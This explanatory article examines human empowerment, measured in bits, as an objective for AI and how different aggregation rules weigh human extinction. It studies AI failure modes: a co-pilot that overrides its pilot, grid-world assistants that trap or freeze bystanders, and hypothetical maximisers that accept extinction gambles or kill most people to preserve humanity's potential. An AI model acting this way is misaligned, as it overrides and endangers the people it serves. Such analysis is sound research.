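# Total human empowerment as an objective for AI, and the weight it gives to human extinction

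## What is human empowerment, and why total it over humanity?

Empowerment is a formal measure of how much control an agent has over future outcomes. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending and receiving messages, and is usually measured in bits. A person who can reliably choose among k outcomes has log2(k) bits of empowerment. Some researchers propose human empowerment as an objective for AI systems. An AI with this objective would keep as many outcomes as it can within people's reach and let them choose, so its designers would not have to specify what people value or train it to guess.

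Most of the published work concerns one machine and one person. An AI acting for everyone would need a single score for all of humanity, and the simplest candidate is the sum of everybody's bits. Human extinction would bring that sum to zero permanently. Some projects that would greatly widen human options might also carry a small chance of ending humanity, and an AI that maximises the sum has to weigh the added options against that risk. The way its designers add up people's bits determines how much weight extinction gets, whether or not they intend it, and different methods give very different weights.

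The objective is a research proposal. So far, researchers have demonstrated it in grid worlds, computer games, a coding assistant and a robot that follows people around.

### Control measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a general measure of how well placed an agent is, one that would cover the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee and the balance in a person's bank account. They argued that more of each means more options. Counting the available actions, much as Othello players do when they favour positions with many legal moves, measures this only partly, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. So they used channel capacity, the standard measure of how much information a noisy line can carry.

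Suppose a sender picks one symbol from a list, and a receiver gets a symbol that noise may have altered. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the received symbol reveals, on average, about the one sent. It depends partly on the sender's habits, since someone who always sends the same symbol reveals nothing by it. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any sending habits could achieve over that line. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's next n actions, A, as the message, and the state of its senses n steps later, S, as what arrives:

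empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each sequence of actions, and I is the mutual information.

A person stands in a corridor with four doors, each of which reliably opens onto a different room. Anyone who sees where the person ends up knows which door they picked, so the person has log2(4) = 2 bits of empowerment. If a faulty mechanism instead opens one of the four doors at random, whichever one the person tries, no one can tell from the room which door they tried, and empowerment is 0. If the chosen door opens 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, empowerment is about 0.64 bits, so a 30% failure rate reduces it by roughly two thirds. If every door works but two of them lead to the same room, empowerment is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits.

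The scale is logarithmic, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes within reach. Twenty bits correspond to about a million outcomes, and going from one million to two million adds one bit, just as going from one to two does. The measure also depends on what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who never opens a door has the same 2 bits as someone about to open it.

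In the original definition, the message must reach the agent's own senses. If a neurosurgeon can see that a patient makes a particular neuron fire, but the patient never perceives any effect of it, that neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Later authors often use the state of the world instead of the agent's senses, which is more natural when the question is what happens to humanity.

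The results are sensitive to the number of steps, n, which is the time horizon. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, illustrate this with a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Nothing in the maze is random, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on where it starts, so empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. With a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a small room can score the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so every cell scores about 6.6 bits and the measure gives no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

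For extinction, a horizon that is too short is more worrying than one that is too long. A catastrophe after the horizon doesn't affect today's score, so empowerment gives an AI with a ten-year horizon no reason to avoid something that kills everyone in year eleven. But a longer horizon takes more computation. The maze has 5^5 = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, and each further step multiplies that number by five.

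### From the robot to the person it serves

In early experiments, artificial agents maximised their own empowerment. Such agents balance poles and avoid dead ends without further instruction. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, used the same formula to measure a human's control instead of the robot's. Their robot chooses actions that raise the capacity between the human's actions and the human's senses. They offer this as a rough working version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm. This approach is attractive because the robot needs no definition of "harm", though it must recognise the human and have a model of what the human can do and perceive.

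In one of their simulations, a laser beam keeps a person from passing, and a robot can block the beam without being damaged. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it will go and stand there, even though it was told nothing about lasers or what the person wanted on the other side. Blocking the beam increases the person's empowerment only while they are close enough to walk past it. Their empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them, because it is in their way.

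Salge and Polani point out that a robot maximizing its own empowerment needs no added penalty for destruction, because a destroyed robot controls nothing and so has no empowerment. They report similar effects when the robot looks after a human's empowerment. In a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion shoots the enemies that are about to kill the player. When both are threatened at once, it saves itself first and lets the player take a minor wound, since the player has health to spare and will be better off with a living companion.

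If a death reduces the total by exactly the bits that the person would otherwise have had, then the loss is finite, and enough bits gained elsewhere can outweigh it. The formula also assigns zero to both a dead person and a living one whose actions make no difference to anything.

Salge and Polani do not present empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they say it works best for short-term interactions. They note that human laws, such as environmental rules, often restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and that a robot would need a far longer time horizon to recognise the benefit of such restrictions.

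More recent work has moved from simulated robots to language models, still with one user at a time. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained on the idea that a programmer typing predictable boilerplate has little empowerment, because the next keystrokes carry little information. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of code that is sufficiently predictable to a language model, then stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. Ellis and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It shows that the objective can produce a useful tool, but provides little evidence of how the same objective would behave with a horizon of decades.

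### Cannell's case for empowering humanity

Jacob Cannell presents the most ambitious version of the proposal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values, because empowering people is enough. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any long-range goal will seek power, resources and survival because these help them achieve it. The thesis is usually a reason for alarm about AI, but Cannell applies it to human goals. If nearly every human goal depends on the same few means, then an AI that secures those means for people advances their goals without having to know what those goals are.

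He states the idea mathematically in the discussion under the essay. A person's true values assign a worth to each future moment, and each later period's worth is multiplied by a discount factor below one. As that factor approaches one, and the person cares almost as much about the distant future as about today, the plan that best serves their values and the plan that maximises their power become the same. He claims this for a wide class of values but accepts that it fails for someone who wants to die.

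From there he argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could share nearly the same design. Both predict how the future might go, find an agent in that future and estimate how much power the agent has. That agent is the AI itself in the selfish design and a human in the altruistic one. An agent about to die has almost no empowerment, so the altruistic AI would protect human lives for the same reason the selfish one would protect itself.

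Cannell cites some small-scale evidence from experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant helps a "leader" through a grid world without knowing the leader's goal. The assistant opens a door for the leader, and it moves out of the way so that the leader can reach a reward at the end of a tunnel, provided it plans far enough ahead. When it plans less far ahead, it blocks the tunnel, because the leader would have fewer options inside.

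Cannell's title includes "(almost)" because he thinks empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up $100 worth of future options, so an AI that maximises only empowerment would always advise against the meal. Cannell concedes this and suggests that the AI learn people's short-term wants directly, which he expects to be the easier task.

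His critics think the gap is wider than that. Charlie Steiner objects that such an AI would want him to pile up resources and never spend them, and might prefer to remake him into someone who wants power for its own sake. Another commenter cites an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replies that the game is too short for his argument to apply, and that a real craft with limited fuel would have to land to keep any options. That seems right about the game, but it means the objective is a good guide only over long horizons, where Cannell himself says nobody can compute true channel capacity. Any working system would have to use an approximation, and its behavior would depend heavily on the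 approximation's errors.

A third objection is to measuring empowerment as channel capacity at all. Imagine a person at a keyboard wired to a box that scrambles every keystroke and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each keystroke leads to a different universe, so the person has enormous empowerment by this measure, but they cannot steer towards a universe they would like. Because of worries like this, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces channel capacity with a measure based on the goals a person can attain. The two measures agree in the simplest case, where a person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty again has log2(k) bits.

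### One score for eight billion people

An AI that serves one person can compare two plans by that person's empowerment under each, but an AI that serves everyone has to compare the empowerment of eight billion people, and most plans will raise it for some and lower it for others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies the smallest case, a grid world with an assistant, a user and a bystander, and finds that an assistant devoted to the user can reduce the bystander's empowerment without anyone intending it. An AI can't always avoid such conflicts by being careful. Salge and colleagues describe some shared environments in which one agent's empowerment can rise only if another's falls, and others in which everyone's can rise together.

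The AI needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many people's empowerment, over time and under uncertainty, into one score. Suppose a plan takes Ana from 10 bits to 14 and Ben from 10 bits to 7. The plan is an improvement if the rule adds up the bits, since the sum rises from 20 to 21, but a loss if the rule counts only the person with the least, since the minimum falls from 10 to 7. Channel capacity is defined for one agent at a time, so it does not determine which rule is right. Salge and Polani say that they have not treated the true multi-agent case. Heitzig and Potham list aggregation across several humans among the things that the earlier work leaves out. Cannell says in the comments that his proposal leaves open how to compute the aggregate. He wonders whether treating humanity as one coordinated agent would work, but is not sure yet.

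The rule also has to score plans whose outcomes are uncertain. The usual method is to take the expected value, which means multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the products. A coin flip between 10 bits and 20 bits has an expected value of 15 bits, so an AI that maximises expected value will treat the flip as being as good as a certain 15 bits. Adding everyone's bits and taking the expected value gives the simple total.

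Extinction is the extreme case for any such rule because the sum falls to zero and nobody is left to raise it. A disaster that killed half of humanity might halve the sum but leave survivors who could rebuild. One death hardly changes a sum over billions of people, and Cannell remarks that an AI devoted to humanity as a whole might therefore tolerate some suicides that an AI devoted to a single person would prevent.

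A rule for weighing extinction risk can be too cautious or too permissive. It may lead to freezing, which means refusing every project with more than a minute extinction risk, however large the gain. That would rule out many large projects, because we can rarely prove that one won't end in catastrophe. Or the rule may allow gambles that almost nobody would accept on humanity's behalf, as long as the potential gain is large enough.

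A simple example makes it possible to compare rules. There are 8 billion people, and each has 20 bits. Somebody proposes a project, say a powerful new technology. If it succeeds, everyone gains b bits. With probability p it ends humanity instead. Under the simple total the two choices score as follows:

- Decline the project: 8 billion × 20 = 160 billion bits.
- Accept it: (1 − p) × 8 billion × (20 + b) bits, plus p × 0 for the case in which humanity ends.

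If b is 1, success doubles the number of outcomes within each person's reach and raises the total from 160 billion bits to 168 billion. Every aggregation rule implies a break-even risk, which is the highest p at which the AI would still accept the project.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a person's empowerment over a lifetime, and 20 bits is a round figure that would change with the time horizon. The example also assumes that everyone has the same power, that the population is fixed, and that the only possible outcomes are full success and extinction, and it covers a single period. Real projects are more complicated in each of these respects, and some of the simplifications affect the answer substantially.

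## How much extinction risk does a simple total accept?

An AI maximising the simple total would accept some risk of extinction in exchange for more empowerment, even though extinction scores zero. In the example of 8 billion people with 20 bits each, if success gives everyone one more permanent bit, the AI would go ahead at any extinction risk below about 4.8%. The arithmetic here and in the rest of the section is this reference's own, except where it comes from a named source.

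### The break-even formula

From here on, b is the number of bits each person already has, and g (instead of b, as above) is the number that success adds. With N people alive and a probability p of extinction, the AI accepts the project if

(1 − p) × N × (b + g) > N × b

N cancels, and rearranging gives

p < g / (b + g)

With b = 20 and g = 1, the break-even risk is 1/21, or 4.8%. Population size cancels out, so the figure would be the same for a village of 800 people. The length of the future also cancels out, as long as the extra bit arrives immediately and lasts as long as humanity does.

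The break-even risk depends on how large the gain is relative to what people already have. A project that adds 5% to everyone's bits has a break-even risk of 4.8%, whether they start with 20 bits or 2,000. But if the project adds one bit per person, the break-even risk is 9.1% for people who have 10 bits and 0.1% for people who have 1,000. Nobody has measured b, so we can't say which of these is closer to the truth.

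Scoring extinction as zero doesn't by itself make the AI freeze, because zero is only 20 bits per person below the current level. Channel capacity gives a dead person 0 bits. The loss would be infinite if the AI instead scored a dead person as the logarithm of zero outcomes, which is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham give their own measure the same lower bound by requiring that every state of the world satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals.

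A 4.8% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 380 million lives, which is a lot to give up to double everyone's options. The trade is acceptable under the simple total because each life counts as 20 bits, so a gain of one bit each for 20 people makes up for one death.

Any rule that maximises expected utility, where utility is a score for how good each outcome is, has a break-even risk of this kind. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1%. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the higher GDP must accept some probability of human extinction to get it. Under the simple total, a comparable project that adds 0.1% to everyone's bits breaks even at an extinction risk of about one in a thousand. Stefánsson grants that some people will find such trades hard to accept, but points out that we risk our lives slightly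 when we cross the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

That is a fair argument for accepting some risk, but a weaker one for any particular number. It also extends reasoning about one person's death to everyone's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a reason to treat the two differently: people can hedge against individual deaths by having children, so we may be right to accept a higher risk of dying ourselves than humanity should accept of dying out.

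The same arithmetic limits how much the AI would give up for safety. To remove an existing one-in-a-million risk of extinction, it would sacrifice at most a millionth of the total, or 160,000 bits, which is the combined empowerment of 8,000 people. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) derived the general version of this limit in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*. An agent that maximises expected utility will sacrifice only a limited share of utility to prevent a catastrophe, and that limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability.

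### Gains that reach few people or don't last

Few projects benefit everyone forever. If only 1 million of the 8 billion people gain one bit each, success adds 1 million bits to a total of 160 billion, and the break-even risk drops to about 6 in a million.

Or suppose that everyone gains one bit for only the first 10 years of a future that would last a million years without extinction, with 8 billion people alive throughout. Extinction would remove 20 bits per person in each of the million years, while the project adds one bit per person in ten of them, so the break-even risk is about 5 in 10 million. This counts the options of people who aren't born yet, which is open to dispute.

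For small gains, a good approximation is

break-even risk ≈ (share of people who gain) × (share of the future in which they gain) × g / b

If 1 million people gain one bit of empowerment for 10 years, a simple total accepts an extinction risk of about 6 in 100 billion in exchange. Extinction permanently removes everyone's empowerment, so even a very small chance of it outweighs a narrow or temporary gain.

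This result depends largely on the assumption of a million-year future. If the AI discounts scores by a factor of 0.97 per year, the first ten years make up about 26% of the total, and the break-even risk for the ten-year gain rises from 5 in 10 million to about 1.3%.

Without discounting, the simple total would nearly paralyze an AI deciding on ordinary projects, though not in a predictable way. Take an irrigation scheme that helps a million farmers for a decade. Nobody can estimate its effect on the probability of human extinction to within 6 in 100 billion. The scheme might raise that probability slightly through an unforeseen chain of events, or lower it by making a famine and a war less likely. The AI's decision would depend almost entirely on its guess about this effect rather than on the benefit to the farmers.

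Designers could tell the AI to ignore any risk below some threshold, as regulators often do with risks they consider trivial. Stefánsson objects that trivial risks add up. A regulator who assesses chemicals one at a time may approve a set that is dangerous as a whole. Similarly, 100,000 projects that each carry an independent one-in-a-million chance of extinction carry a combined chance of about 9.5%.

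### Bits or outcomes?

An extra bit doubles the number of outcomes each person can reach, from about a million to about two million. If the AI added up outcomes instead of bits, the same project would double the total, and the break-even risk would be 50%. If everyone starts with b bits and permanently gains g more, the break-even risk is g / (b + g) when the AI adds up bits and 1 − 2^(−g) when it adds up outcomes. The table shows both risks for people who start with 20 bits.

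| Bits that success adds | Break-even risk, counting bits | Break-even risk, counting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 99.9999% |

The choice of unit makes no difference when an AI serves one person and knows what each plan will lead to, because the plan with the most outcomes also has the most bits. Salge and Polani quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's resolution to act so as to increase "the total number of choices", which someone could follow by maximising either outcomes or bits. The two units can rank plans differently only when the AI has to average over chances or add across people, and a rule for weighing extinction has to do both.

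One argument for counting outcomes assumes that a person wants one particular outcome, which is equally likely to be any of a huge number of possible ones. Doubling the number of outcomes they can reach then doubles the chance that the one they want is among them. If getting that outcome were all that mattered, a coin flip between doubled options and death would be a fair bet. But most people also value being alive when they can't get what they most want. Many of the outcomes a person can reach are also near-duplicates, so the second million probably adds less than the first.

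The best argument for bits comes from Heitzig and Potham. They require that a person's power across two situations that don't affect each other equal the sum of their power in each. For example, someone who can choose among 4 jobs (2 bits) and, separately, among 8 places to live (3 bits) has 32 combinations, or 5 bits. They prove that a measure of one person's power must be a logarithm to meet this requirement and several weaker ones.

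Their proof doesn't establish that an AI should take the expected value of bits, though. For uncertain futures, their axioms allow three kinds of formula. The first is the plain expected value. The second can rank gambles by the expected number of outcomes when there is one person and a single decision, which gives the 50% figure again. They choose the third, which penalises uncertainty, because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty. The designers therefore have to decide how much risk a given gain is worth, because information theory and the axioms don't settle it.

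Adding across people gives a more practical reason to avoid counting outcomes. One person with 53 bits can reach more outcomes than 8 billion people with 20 bits each (about 9.0 million billion against 8.4 million billion). An AI that added up outcomes would sacrifice the rest of humanity to give one person 53 bits. If it added up bits, that person would count for less than three people with 20 bits each. Apart from I/O counts, this is the strongest reason to work in bits, even though a 4.8% break-even risk is still far higher than most people would tolerate.

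Whichever unit the designers choose, a technology that doubles the number of available outcomes may add less than a full bit. Heitzig and Potham show that when people make mistakes in choosing, having more options can reduce their power, because they attain each goal less reliably.

### One shared risk or eight billion separate ones

A single event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody this year has the same expected number of deaths, 8,000, as 8 billion unconnected accidents that each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The expected loss is also the same, at 160,000 bits, so the simple total treats the two as equally bad within that year. But the accidents would almost always kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the single event would almost certainly kill nobody but could end humanity.

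Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, show that a plain sum of utilities is always neutral in this way, and so is standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money. They discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three environmental problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would address the one-in-a-million risk first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

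Over longer periods the simple total does distinguish between the two cases. If 8,000 people die in accidents, the survivors can have children, whereas extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models both kinds of risk and finds that reproduction can at least partly make up for individual deaths, but that nothing makes up for extinction. An AI that counts later years will therefore weigh the shared risk more heavily.

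Some people want extinction to count for more than the deaths it causes, even within a single period. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes the common view that the deaths of billions are only part of what would make extinction so terrible. A rule that reflects this view has to be averse to catastrophes, so when the expected number of deaths is the same, it must favour a likely small loss over an unlikely huge one.

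### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk fairly, that is, for making people's chances of dying more equal. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. Either Ann dies for certain, or each of them faces an independent 50% risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The second option is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that the village loses both doctors.

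This holds for any two independent risks. Suppose Ann's risk is p₁ and Bob's is a smaller p₂, and we move an amount d from Ann to Bob without making his risk larger than hers. The chance that both die goes from p₁p₂ to (p₁ − d)(p₂ + d), an increase of d(p₁ − p₂ − d). The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, so the fairer split must also raise the chance that neither dies by the same amount.

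Keeney concluded that anyone who always prefers the fairer spread must be risk prone about deaths. They would gamble on the number of deaths instead of accepting a certain loss of the same expected size. They therefore treat each further death as a little less bad than the one before, and give extinction less weight than they would if every death counted equally. Concern for equal outcomes can also reduce the weight given to extinction, because extinction leaves nobody better off than anybody else. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends a family of criteria that take account of inequality in outcomes. Rheinberger and Treich apply one of them to two people and a coin toss. It ranks a toss that decides whether both live or both die above a toss that decides which of them dies.

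Someone who wants each further death to count for more than the last must instead prefer that one of 100 people die for certain over giving each an independent 1% risk. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, put this choice to members of the public, and most chose the certain death (100 out of 118, according to Rheinberger and Treich). When other researchers repeated the experiment, however, 42 of 53 people preferred to spread the risk. Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review also find no aversion to catastrophes. In one of them, 222 people compared a single London Underground accident that kills 25 to 30 people with separate accidents that kill as many in total. The single accident seemed worse to 20% of them, and the separate accidents seemed worse to 67%. Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are poor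 evidence of what people think about extinction.

Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent, so it is less of an obstacle for extinction than it looks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop that assumption. In one example, two people face independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. If each instead faces a risk of 3/8 and they never die together, the result is both fairer and less catastrophic. They also prove that when each person's own risk is fixed, the most catastrophic arrangement is the one in which the risks coincide as far as possible. An event that kills either everyone or no one has this arrangement, and it is also perfectly equal because everyone faces the same probability of death. The risk can be made less catastrophic without being made less fair, for instance if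 each continent runs its own separately built version of a dangerous system, so that one failure doesn't bring down the others.

The conflict also nearly disappears if the rule counts every death equally and adds an extra penalty only when everybody dies. If eight billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, there is practically no chance that all of them will die, so the penalty almost never affects how an AI spreads ordinary risks. In such cases, an AI following this rule would neither promote fairness nor work against it.

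The penalty has another drawback. Rheinberger and Treich point out that rules sensitive to catastrophes can violate the Pareto principle, under which an option that everyone prefers should win. Suppose the choice is between a shared one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a separate 1.1-in-a-million risk of death for each person. Anyone who cares only about their own survival prefers the shared risk. An AI that counts extinction as, say, twice as bad as the deaths it involves would choose the separate risks, and 800 more people would die on average. The AI would be making everyone less safe, though many people might agree to that for the sake of humanity's survival.

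If extinction counts as m times the bits it destroys, the break-even risk for a permanent gain to everyone becomes g / (mb + g). In the 20-bit example, m = 10 lowers it from 4.8% to 0.5%, and m = 1,000 lowers it to 0.005%. No finite m makes the AI refuse every risk. Rheinberger and Treich describe how the judge Richard Posner tried to put a monetary value on extinction in 2004. He used $28 million per life, a value inflated to reflect the horror of extinction. When Rheinberger and Treich wrote, more than a decade later, the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million. The ratio of the two values gives an m of about 3.5, and the AI would then still accept a 1.4% chance of extinction in return for one more bit for each person.

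## Whose options count, and are they counted separately or together?

The break-even risks so far come from adding up each person's 20 bits as separate quantities. That works when Ana and Ben each choose their own lunch, but not when they share control of one thing. People share control of much that affects human survival, such as governments and nuclear weapons.

### Two switches and one lamp

Ana and Ben each have a switch for the same lamp, and flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. If Ben leaves his switch alone and Ana knows its position, she alone decides whether the lamp is on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin that she can't see, the lamp is on half the time whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. The same goes for Ben. Acting together, they can always turn the lamp on or off, and the lamp has only two states, so their joint empowerment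 is 1 bit.

Adding their separate scores gives 2 bits if the AI assumes that the other person's switch doesn't move, and 0 if it assumes that the other person acts at random. The sum is correct only by coincidence. For instance, if each person flips their switch unexpectedly about 11% of the time, the other has half a bit, and the sum is 1 bit.

The overcount can be enormous. Suppose a project would give all 8 billion people a switch for the same lamp. If the AI calculates each person's empowerment with everyone else's switch held still, and adds up the scores, the project adds 1 bit per person. The break-even risk is again 4.8%, so the AI would accept up to that chance of human extinction to complete the project. If the AI counts everyone's options jointly, the project adds 1 bit to a total of 160 billion, and the break-even risk is about 6 in a trillion.

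A referendum shows the opposite error. Suppose 8 billion people vote yes or no and the majority wins. If the AI knows how everyone else will vote and the result isn't close, no single vote changes it, so each voter has 0 bits, even though the voters together decide the outcome. If the AI treats everyone else's vote as a coin toss, each voter has a tiny amount of control, and the sum is about 0.46 bits for any large electorate. Abolishing the vote would therefore lower the total by half a bit at most. Stopping a pandemic or deflecting an asteroid also takes many people acting together, and an AI that added up separate scores might let such abilities decay if nobody needed them before its time horizon.

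The obvious fix is to treat humanity as a single agent, an idea Cannell wondered about. The AI would treat everyone's actions together as one message and measure how much that message can change the world. The lamp then scores 1 bit no matter how many switches it has, and 8 billion people with 20 bits each of fully independent options still score 160 billion bits.

But a joint score assumes perfect coordination, because channel capacity is a maximum over every possible combination of actions, including ones that rival governments would never agree to carry out. The joint score also doesn't depend on who holds the power. If Ben dies, Ana can still work the lamp, and the joint score is still 1 bit. If one ruler took over every switch in the world, the joint score might not fall. An AI that maximised it would often have very little reason to protect any particular human, though it would have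 a strong reason to protect humanity as a whole.

### People outside the total

An assistant can do a lot of damage to someone whose empowerment doesn't count towards its score. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often this happens in 400 randomly generated grids of 5 by 5 cells. In each grid, a user and a bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. Boxes and walls get in their way. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, either by raising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal and helping them reach it. The paper counts the bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment over the run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

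The table shows the share of grids in which this happened, with 100 grids for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

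The objective made no significant difference for assistants that had to walk up to a box to move it, but it made a large difference for assistants that could move any box. More powerful assistants didn't always do more harm. The researchers suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way, if it has the right objective.

They also looked at the worst cases. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow gap out of boxes and parked in it. In one grid a box had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner. The goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, probably because they treated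 the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistants had less reason to do this, since their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. (The same assumption would give Ana and Ben 0 bits each.)

These percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere, because the program that generated the grids searched for layouts in which boxes could trap the user, which made conflicts over space likely. They also measure only how often the bystander lost control, not how much. The comparison with a random assistant is debatable too. An assistant that leaves a trapped bystander alone counts as disempowering them, because a random one would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

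The researchers then tried the simplest remedy, an objective that adds the user's bits to the bystander's. They call it joint empowerment, but it has the lamp problem because it sums two separate scores. They tested it on 110 new layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour, and that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

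So adding people to the total protects them somewhat, but leaves those already in it worse off. The largest group an AI might leave out is people who haven't been born yet.

### Humanity's potential

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), starts from the potential of humanity as a whole instead of from individuals. By potential he means roughly the range of futures still open to humanity. In a 2019 talk, Ord said that extinction would eliminate "all possibilities but one". A single possibility amounts to log2(1) = 0 bits, so potential and the simple total are both zero at extinction, but they differ for almost every outcome short of it.

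Suppose a catastrophe kills all but 10,000 people, who have the knowledge and resources to rebuild. With 20 bits of empowerment each, they have 200,000 bits in total, so total empowerment on that day has fallen by 99.9999%. But humanity's potential may be nearly intact, because the survivors' descendants could still build any civilisation that was possible before the catastrophe.

Now suppose that nobody dies but a totalitarian regime takes over the world and can never be removed. People still choose their meals, friends and hobbies, and have 15 bits each instead of 20, so the total falls by only a quarter. Ord calls this a "world in chains" and puts it in the same category as extinction, because only a narrow range of terrible futures is left. Even a joint empowerment score might not reflect this loss, because the rulers could always choose to free everyone, and that option counts even if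 they would never take it.

Ord's concept of humanity's potential also depends on how good the possible futures are, not just how many there are. He objects to the futures that remain after a catastrophe because they are bad, and a million terrible futures wouldn't make up for the loss of a good one. An empowerment score doesn't measure how good futures are, so anyone who uses it as an objective has to hope that people with many options will choose good ones.

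An AI that maximized only potential would also be dangerous. Suppose it has to choose between a 1% chance of extinction and a plan that kills all but 10,000 people, who are then certain to rebuild. It would choose the plan, which preserves more potential, and kill nearly everyone alive. An AI that maximized a simple total could make the same choice. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, and the survivors took 1,000 years to recover fully, the plan would lose at most 0.1% of all the bits that people will ever have, while the 1% risk would lose an expected 1%. An AI that counted only the people alive today would accept the 1% risk instead.

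Ord doesn't recommend anything of this kind. He lists the immediate harm to everyone alive as one of five separate reasons to prevent such catastrophes. The others are the loss of the future, our debt to past generations, the recklessness we would show by failing to prevent them, and the chance that we are the only intelligent life in the universe.

### The people who would have lived later

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thinks most people would say the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could prevent almost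 all of human history.

Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Whether an AI that maximizes total human empowerment agrees with him depends on whom it counts. If it counts only the living, the total is 160 billion bits in peace, 1.6 billion after the 99% war and zero after the 100% war, so going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%. If it counts everyone in a million-year future, and the survivors of the 99% war recover within 1,000 years, that war removes at most 0.1% of the total, while killing the last 1% removes at least 99.9%.

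On what philosophers call an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, so if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation died peacefully of old age, the end of humanity would add nothing bad to those deaths. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because it prevents what would have come afterwards. An AI that maximizes total empowerment takes an equivalence view if the total covers only living people, and a further-loss view if it covers all generations.

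The main argument for an equivalence view is that people who never exist don't miss anything. Ord writes that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since merely possible people can't suffer, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer finds Ord's case for caring about the distant future incomplete.

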